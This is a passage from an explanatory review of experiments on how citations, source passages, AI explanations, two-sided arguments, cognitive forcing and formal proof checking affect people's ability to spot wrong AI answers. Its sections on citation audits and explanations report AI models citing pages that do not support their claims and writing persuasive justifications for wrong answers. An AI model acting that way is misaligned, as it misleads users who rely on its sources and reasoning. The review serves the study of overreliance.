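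In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one reference with a broken or irrelevant link. This changed trust by −0.02 points (95% interval about −0.05 to +0.01). They conclude that references create trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". The result supports a narrower claim, that people did not react to one bad link in an answer whose other links were sound. To notice the bad link, they would usually have had to click on it.

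One of Google's original answers, to a question about government policy to fight inflation, recommended higher government spending and lower taxes. These are remedies for deflation, and the answer cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Although this reference contained evidence against the answer, inflation was one of three topics on which including references significantly raised people's average trust in the answer.

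### Checking as a sign of distrust

Ding and colleagues interpret their results using an idea from the philosopher Annette Baier, author of the 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust." On this view, trusting someone means not monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, leaves the car at the garage instead of staying to watch. A citation lets readers monitor the chatbot. They may trust an answer more because they could check it, but checking it would be a sign that they trust it less.

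Monitoring has some advantages over a rating as a measure of trust because it records what people do. But people skip checks for many reasons, such as being in a hurry or not caring much about the answer. A check doesn't always indicate distrust either, since someone may open a source just to learn more about the subject.

The idea must also take account of earlier monitoring to fit with O'Neill's argument that people place trust well when they can check specific claims. A customer may leave the car at the garage because they carefully inspected the last three repairs and found nothing wrong. The customer monitors little now, but the earlier inspections warrant the trust. Someone who has never looked at a source monitors just as little, with much less justification.

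In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people hovered over citations in 193 of 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.77%. They trusted those answers less. The researchers describe this as a decrease in trust when people checked, which could suggest that checking caused it. But nobody was randomly assigned to check, and at least three explanations fit the result:

- People who already doubted an answer were more likely to check it.
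- People lost trust when they saw an irrelevant or disreputable address.
- Some people, or some kinds of question, tended to produce both low ratings and more checks.

Hovering is also a crude measure, because it showed only a web address and some hovers may have been accidental. In the group with five citations, 59 of 101 people hovered at least once, compared with 24 of 96 in the group with one. Five citations may have given people more reason to look, or just more numerals for the mouse to pass over.

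*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that what people find in a source affects how they rate the AI's justification. People who opened a source rated the justification lower than people who didn't, by 0.25 points out of 7 when the answer was right and 0.79 points when it was wrong. Earlier doubts could fully explain the larger gap for wrong answers only if people already doubted those answers more. It seems likelier that some people found a conflict between the source and the answer. Settling the question would take an experiment that randomly assigned some people to open the sources.

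### Whether sources help people reject wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. They asked 308 Americans eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI system, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT to justify either the right or the wrong answer.

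| Display | H | F | d′ | Correct judgements, AI right 50% of the time | Correct judgements, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 51.5% | 74.2% |

The first two columns are from Kim and colleagues, and the others are derived from them. When people saw only the answer, d′ was negative because they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answers tended to sound more plausible.

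Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. On its own, the increase for wrong answers could be due to chance (95% interval about −2 to +11 points), but it is consistent with earlier research in which explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers.

When an answer had no explanation, sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, so people distinguished between the two better rather than just accepting more or fewer answers overall. The benefit was smaller when the answer also included an explanation, as most assistants' answers do. Sources then raised acceptance of right answers by only 1.7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 5.9, and the resulting increase in the gap between the two could be due to chance.

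Sources alone produced the most correct judgements when half the answers were wrong. If the rates at which people accepted correct and wrong answers stayed the same, sources with an explanation would produce more correct judgements once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Sources alone would still help people reject more of the wrong answers.

People also rejected wrong answers more often when the explanation contradicted itself, accepting 69.7% of them, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One claimed that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there. Kim and colleagues did not plant these contradictions, so the comparison is between different questions,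 and the wrong answers to those three may have been easier to reject for other reasons.

### How both findings can hold

Ding and colleagues found that citations made people more trusting, while Kim and colleagues found that sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. These results are compatible, and an effect similar to the first also appeared in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Adding sources to a wrong answer without an explanation raised ratings of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, even though people accepted the answer less often. For right answers, the rating rose from 2.58 to 4.45. Average ratings alone would not have shown that people's decisions improved.

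The quality of the sources matters too. Kim and colleagues used real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate, even for wrong answers, so someone who opened one could often discover that Theta was mistaken. The random addresses that Ding and colleagues used didn't allow this kind of check. They also didn't record which of the chatbot's answers were right, so their experiment can't show whether the added trust was warranted.

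People who opened a source rejected 37.0% of wrong answers, compared with 24.2% for people who saw sources but left them closed and 19.5% for people shown no sources. Those who opened a source still accepted 63% of wrong answers, even though the page was real and relevant. Some may have read only part of the page or missed the relevant passage.

Overall, sources raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected by about 8 percentage points. People opened a source for a quarter of the wrong answers. If these people would otherwise have performed like everyone else, a rough estimate is that those cases account for 4.4 of the 8 points. The rest comes from people who never opened a source, but their improvement could easily be chance.

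A smaller study by the same team shows how sources can help a user correct a mistake. Sixteen people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer at first. The participant then checked the sources, which gave the correct size, noticed the mistake and got the right answer.

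### How often people open cited pages

The share of people who look at sources varies enormously with the setting.

| Setting | What people did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, online experiment | Hovered over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Kim and colleagues, think-aloud study | Checked a source | 63.8% of cases with sources |
| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | Opened at least one source | 25.8% of answers with sources |

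The think-aloud study probably overstates how much people normally check sources, because a researcher was watching on a video call and had suggested asking for them. In the online experiment, most people (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time, so the average of 26% describes few of the participants.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants. Engagement with references was highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some assistants with poor references. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but these students rarely checked references even though their task gave them a reason to.

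In two experiments with different layouts, participants hovered over sources more often than they clicked on them. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), the average participant clicked on 0.32 to 0.85 sources, depending on the layout, but hovered 3.8 to 26.7 times. Participants clicked least when hovering already showed details of the source. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) also recorded fewer than one click per round with every design. Hovering may be enough to recognise a disreputable publisher, but it can't establish that a particular sentence is true.

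People check even less in everyday searching. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzes the browsing of 900 American adults. They made 68,879 searches in a month, and 12,593 of those produced an AI summary, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes the main result, that people clicked a link in the AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with one.

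People can also check a summary by clicking an ordinary search result. They clicked one in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without. The difference doesn't by itself prove that summaries discourage clicking, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of query than others. But *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) describes a newer paper by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen that attributes a 40% fall in clicks to AI Overviews. Many of the missing clicks would not have been checks, since people often visit a page just to get the answer.

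Other figures seem to contradict Pew's. *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers* (Jarboe, 2026) reports data from the research company GWI in which 50% of daily AI Overview users clicked on sources, compared with 14% of occasional users. The figures may differ because Pew counted visits and GWI counted people. For example, someone who sees 200 summaries and opens two sources has a click rate of 1% but still counts as a person who clicks on sources.

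Google recently began giving website owners click rates for its AI features. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) found in a check of ten sites that the rate for AI features was less than half the rate for web search. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) notes that other owners report rates equal to or better than those for normal search. These rates measure how often people click through to one site, not how many readers open at least one of an answer's sources.

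### Whether cited pages support the claims

A citation can fail because the page does not exist, is about something else, or covers the right subject but does not contain the claim. Li and Aral found an example of the last kind in Google's answer about vaccines. It recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, but the page it cited recommended boosters for a much wider range of ages. A 50-year-old reader could have come away with the wrong advice.

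Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested citations from 14 models on 130 research questions. The models worked as deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a cited report. The researchers applied three tests to each citation:

1. Does the link open a readable page?
2. Is the page about the same topic as the claim?
3. Does the page support the specific facts in the claim?

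Another language model applied the second and third tests. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

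Nearly all the links worked, and most led to relevant pages, but far fewer led to pages that supported the claims citing them. Opus 4.6 scored lower than the older Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored lower than the older GPT-5.2. The companies have released more capable models since, so these rates may not describe their current products.

Because of this pattern, a reader who checks only that a cited page is on topic learns very little about whether it supports the claim. For GPT-5.4, 93.7% of citations led to a relevant page, but only 47.7% led to one that supported the claim. If every supporting page is also relevant, then finding that a page is relevant raises the chance of support only from 48% to 51%.

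Some of the study's methods probably made the support rates too low. A claim failed if the cited page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers' program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it wasn't meant to support. For the relevance test, the judge saw only 5,000 characters of each page. If the same limit applied to the support test, the judge would have missed any evidence further down. The researchers calibrated the support test by reviewing 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions, but this can't correct for text the judge never saw.

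Another audit, by Du and colleagues (2025), found much higher rates. The cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Onweller and colleagues drew some of their questions from Du and colleagues' benchmark, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The models differed, as did the rules for matching claims with citations and judging support, so a support rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

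The same paper describes a third benchmark, DRACO, which used 100 tasks based on real requests to the AI search company Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality. This score is based on a set of criteria, not the share of citations that support their claims, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two benchmarks' results.

Invented sources are a separate problem. Onweller and colleagues cite research by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that found citation hallucination rates of 11% to 57% when commercially deployed models wrote references in scientific writing. An agent that copies web addresses from its search results has less opportunity to invent a source than a model that writes a reference from memory, which may be why so few links failed in the deep research test.

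Models' citations seemed to support their claims less often when the models could search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on two models' searches from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17%, and Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. At every limit, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. The figures for the two-search limit may come from very few citations, since the published percentages fit samples as small as 14 for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Opus. But GPT-5.4's share also fell from 46% to 17% between the limits of 10 and 150, so its decline doesn't depend on the two-search figure.

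Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. The way some systems divide work between agents may add to the problem. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a system in which one agent reads web pages and writes a short research note, and another writes the report from such notes. Readers see the finished text and its links, but not the notes. If the first agent makes a mistake, the report can match the note perfectly and still misrepresent the page.

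### How many unsupported claims a reader would catch

The rates for opening and support can be combined in a simple example. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined answers from four AI search engines and found an average of nine citations in each answer that had any in the text. Suppose that a person reads 100 such answers, that each citation belongs to a different claim, and that the reader sometimes opens one citation chosen at random. Let r be the share of answers in which the reader opens a citation, s the share of citations that support their claims, and q the chance that the reader recognises an unsupported claim after opening the page. Then

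unsupported claims = 900 × (1 − s)

unsupported claims caught = 100 × r × (1 − s) × q

The table assumes a perfect reader (q = 1). Its three opening rates are 1% from Pew, 12% for ChatGPT from Ouyang and Narechania's study, and 26% from Kim and colleagues' experiment.

| Answers in which the reader opens a citation | Caught if half of citations support their claims | Caught if 90% do | Share of unsupported claims caught |
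|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 of 450 | 0.1 of 90 | 0.1% |
| 12% | 6 of 450 | 1.2 of 90 | 1.3% |
| 26% | 13 of 450 | 2.6 of 90 | 2.9% |

Even the most diligent of these readers would miss 97% of the unsupported claims. Better citations would reduce the number of unsupported claims, but readers would still catch the same share of them, rq/9. A reader who recognised only half of the unsupported claims after opening the page would catch half as many as one who recognised them all.

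Readers can catch many more of the unsupported claims that matter to them by choosing which citation to open. Someone who wants to know the dose of a medicine can open the citation for the dose and ignore the other eight. If they do this in 26% of answers and always recognise a lack of support, they will catch 26% of those claims rather than 2.9%. Showing the relevant passage beside the answer could raise both the opening rate and q, because the reader would not have to search a long page.

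A model may state a fact correctly but cite the wrong page, or it may cite a page that supports a false claim. The example therefore estimates how many bad citations a reader would notice, not how many factual errors.

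## Displays that help people tell right answers from wrong ones

A reader who opens a cited page still has to find the part that bears on the claim. A display can help by showing the relevant passage beside the answer. Other designs present arguments on both sides, make people think before they see the AI's answer, or have a program check the answer. A design is clearly better if it raises the rate at which people accept right answers (H) or lowers the rate at which they accept wrong ones (F) without making the other rate worse.

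### Source passages

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of checking facts that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. They asked 162 online participants to each judge 15 of the AI's answers to questions such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs a search program ranked most relevant, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI.

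| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| H | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| F | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The first three rows are the published averages, and the others follow from them. If A is the share of answers accepted and C the share judged correctly, then A = 0.7H + 0.3F and C = 0.7H + 0.3(1 − F), so F = (A − C + 0.3)/0.6.

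Passages saved about 13 seconds per judgement, and accuracy was not measurably lower than with the full article. Explanations saved 20 seconds, but people who saw them accepted well over half of the wrong answers. This problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy because the same people rejected hardly any right answers. Since d′ is similar in all three groups, the explanations mostly made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Passages had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, lowering both H and F by about seven points.

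The explanations would therefore look better with a more accurate AI. If the AI were right 90% of the time and H and F stayed the same, people would judge 92% of answers correctly with explanations, 89% with the article and 84% with passages. With explanations, they would still miss six in ten of the AI's errors, which matters if the facts are going into a medical database.

The instructions to participants may have made the explanations more persuasive. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. But their prompt told the model to justify the answer, and the model only sometimes flagged a wrong one. People who believed they were reading a real check had good reason to defer to it. Participants also couldn't open the article to check the answer themselves.

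Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For short facts, such as a location, it was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations and those with passages, though the difference from the passages group could be chance (p = 0.08). One wrong summary said that feeding predators had raised the breeding success of a rare grouse by 35%. The article reported that nest predation fell from 53% to 22% and that chicks per hen rose by 130%. Three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to confirm such a summary, and people with passages were especially likely to reject answers of this kind. The researchers made this comparison after the main analysis, so it needs a new test.

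The experiment also provides little information about people who ignore the evidence, because the researchers excluded articles for which participants had mostly not opened it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that people do open evidence when it is easy to reach. They asked 208 people to decide, for each of eight factual claims, whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research. Two evidence documents were one click away in the same window. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened a source for about a quarter of the answers that had one. The tasks differed, so the layout may not explain the whole gap.

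Adding an explanation reduced this checking. When there was no explanation, people opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% when there was one. Yet the effect on their decisions was small:

| Display beside the evidence | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

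The differences between displays were not statistically significant, and d′ is about 1.0 in every row. Explanations may do less harm when people can easily compare them with the evidence. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

### Arguments on both sides

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on what readers gain and lose when they see both sides of a question. It used ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones. In the experiment, 80 people each judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and the verdict was right for 78% of the claims. Others saw one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false, with no overall verdict.

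| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict with explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People judging whether claims were true or false accepted the AI's verdict 87% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong. They often found wrong explanations convincing, especially when these quoted Wikipedia. Showing arguments for both sides instead of one raised people's accuracy by 21 points when the verdict was wrong but lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right.

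Showing arguments on both sides leads people to accept fewer of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts but also fewer of its right ones, and barely improves their ability to tell the two apart. That ability, measured by d′, is 0.74 with the one-sided explanation and 0.76 with both sides, if agreeing with ChatGPT's verdict counts as accepting it even for people who didn't see it. Arguments on both sides would lead to more correct judgements only if the AI were right less than about 60% of the time. Palod and colleagues' figures show a similar trade-off between their one-sided and two-sided displays, with the threshold at about 64%. At ChatGPT's actual accuracy, the two-sided display led to about 69% correct judgements, compared with 74% for the one-sided one.

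One of the false claims was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. When ChatGPT argued for the claim, it repeated that Torre ranked third. When it argued against the claim, it correctly ranked him fifth. Both arguments cited Wikipedia. Readers who didn't know the ranking could only guess which argument was right unless they had the relevant passage to check.

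When people explained their decisions, about 42% of their comments described choosing the stronger argument. In another 27%, both arguments supported the same answer, because ChatGPT sometimes failed to defend the false side even when told to. Readers could treat that failure as evidence for the answer both arguments supported. A more capable model might reliably defend either side, which would make the two arguments harder to tell apart.

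Passages gave the best balance between the two columns, but people took 2.5 minutes per claim with them, compared with one minute with the explanation. Showing both took 2.7 minutes and was not significantly better than showing passages alone. The experiment had only 16 people per display, so it could have missed a useful improvement. It also didn't test passages alongside arguments on both sides, which would have let readers settle a dispute like the one about Torre.

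### Clearer steps and outside checks

Changing the layout of the reasoning can make its errors easier to find. Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary text with three interactive versions of the same arithmetic solutions. The most successful version showed each solution as a graph, with quantities in boxes and arrows between them. It kept the problem in view, gave each quantity its own colour, and let students move through the solution one step at a time. Students judged 85.6% of solutions correctly with the graph and 73.5% with text, and they were slightly faster with the graph.

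Nearly all the solutions were wrong, so students could have raised that score just by being more suspicious. But suspicion wouldn't have helped them find the wrong step, which they identified 85.2% of the time with the graph and 66.1% with text. This is good evidence that the graph helped them find mistakes. Each student saw only one correct solution, so there is little evidence about whether the graph also caused false alarms. The graph also differed from the text in several ways, and we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered.

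Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found that numbering the steps, simplifying the language or writing more formally did not consistently help other AI models, acting as readers, to recognise wrong answers. Hedging the answers in which the original model was least confident didn't consistently help either, because a model's confidence was often a poor guide to whether it was right. These findings are compatible with the result with the graph, because an AI reader doesn't get tired or lose its place in a paragraph and so has less to gain from a clearer layout.

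AI readers did better when the rewritten reasoning included new information. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare the solution with other attempts at the same problem and point out where they differed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. These methods raised balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, by about 2 to 9 percentage points. A drawback of the second method is that anyone with access to the stronger model could ask it the question directly.

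The researchers did not test these methods on people. In a separate test, 19 students judged mathematics answers correctly 83.6% of the time when shown only the answers and 80.9% when also shown the model's reasoning. Each figure comes from about 150 judgements, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The students could already solve many of the problems, which left less room for the reasoning to improve their judgements.

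### Making people think first

Some designs leave the explanation unchanged and try to change how people read it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick decisions to get people to think more carefully. They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures.

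Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note about its confidence. The others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the researchers combined them:

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
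|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time if its suggestion appeared immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. So forcing led people to reject some good advice as well as some bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people did much worse than those who had no AI, even with forcing.

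People also found the system more complex with forcing, and those who trusted and liked the system most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. A company that chose between these designs by user preference could easily pick the one that led to more overreliance. The benefit of forcing may also depend on how much people enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoyed thinking hard, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. On the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, both groups gained about equally.

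Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had all 400 of their participants answer alone before they saw advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each person answered two LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. One group saw the ordinary advice. A second also saw a sentence reminding them to verify it. A third saw colours marking the words about which the model was least certain, and a fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. On the LSAT questions, people whose first answer differed from the advice switched to it at these rates:

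| Display | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and implied answers made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but also less likely to follow right advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance, which divides the first rate by the second, and only on the LSAT questions. The evidence for that improvement is weak. Each group gave about 170 usable answers to two questions, so the 95% interval for the 17-point increase in the gap between the two rates runs from roughly −3 to +37.

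It is also unclear how the disclaimer could have helped. The same sentence appeared with right and wrong advice, so it gave no evidence of which was which. It also does not seem to have made people read more carefully, since they spent about as long on the advice as people without a disclaimer. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time.

In the jar task, withholding the final number made people less likely to follow unhelpful advice, but also less likely to follow helpful advice. People had to finish the calculation to find out what the AI recommended, and many didn't. The share who moved at all towards advice that would have improved their estimate fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%.

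Other evidence suggests that thinking first is not enough. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's, yet displayed reasoning still increased their agreement with it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several forcing designs for AI-assisted writing and found few significant differences in overreliance between them. A pause lets people form an opinion to compare with the AI's answer, but it doesn't make that answer easier to check, and it may do little for someone who can't solve the problem.

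### Checking by machine

In mathematics, a program can check an argument that few readers could follow. Mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language such as Lean. A proof checker tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The checker can be much simpler than the system that found the proof, because it doesn't have to come up with the steps.

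A successful check is extremely strong evidence that a proof is valid, because an invalid proof will almost never pass a sound checker. The reader needs to trust only the checker, which anyone can run again, no matter how the AI found the proof.

Experts have used formal proofs for the same reason. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Thomas Hales wanted to convince the world that his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, was correct, and Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself of one of his results. These projects needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. AI has made this work much faster, as a proof from September 2026 shows.

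OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Working together, about 10,000 AI agents proved that the equations allow a fluid starting at rest to reach unbounded speeds in a finite time. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

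People must still check that the formal statement means what the announcement claims. The official problem has four versions, and solving any one of them counts. OpenAI proved versions C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Someone who read only that "fluids can blow up" might assume that this happens without an outside force, which is a different theorem.

The word "smooth" is just as important. If the Lean statement had accidentally allowed any force, a proof could have used an infinite force to produce an infinite speed. Lean would have accepted it, because it would be a valid proof of a much less interesting theorem. A person therefore has to compare the formal definitions of the fluid, the force and the breakdown with the official problem, and check that the proof doesn't assume anything extra. This takes expertise, but far less work than following the whole proof.

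Most questions people ask an AI assistant have no formal statement to prove, but a simpler program can sometimes check part of an answer. For the exam integral that R1 solved, a numerical calculation gives about 0.467. This matches R1's answer, π²/4 − 2, and rules out π²/4 + 2, which is about 4.467. Displaying this result would give a reader who can't do the integral a good reason to accept the answer, provided the program had calculated the integral in the question. No similar calculation can establish whether a medicine is suitable for a particular patient.

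### Comparing the designs

The experiments used different tasks and comparison groups, so the sizes of the effects below are not directly comparable. "Points" are percentage points.

| Design | What the reader has to do | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three source passages (Irons and colleagues) | Read three paragraphs and compare them with the answer | H and F both about 7 points lower than with the full article; 13 seconds faster |
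| AI explanation alone (Irons and colleagues) | Judge whether an argument is sound | H about 7 points higher and F about 33 points higher than with the full article; 20 seconds faster |
| Arguments on both sides (Si and colleagues) | Decide which argument is better | 14 points less accurate when the AI was right and 21 points more accurate when it was wrong, compared with a one-sided explanation |
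| Interactive graph (Zhou and colleagues) | Follow the steps one at a time | Found the wrong step 19 points more often than with text; effect on H unclear |
| Choosing first, waiting or asking for advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | Think about the problem before seeing the AI's suggestion | F 16 points lower; about 5 points less accurate when the AI was right; overall accuracy unchanged |
| Fixed disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | Remember to verify the advice | On LSAT questions, H 5 points higher and F 12 points lower, but weak evidence; no clear benefit on estimates |
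| Machine-checked proof (OpenAI) | Check that the formal statement matches the claim | The checker rejects invalid steps; no experiment on readers |
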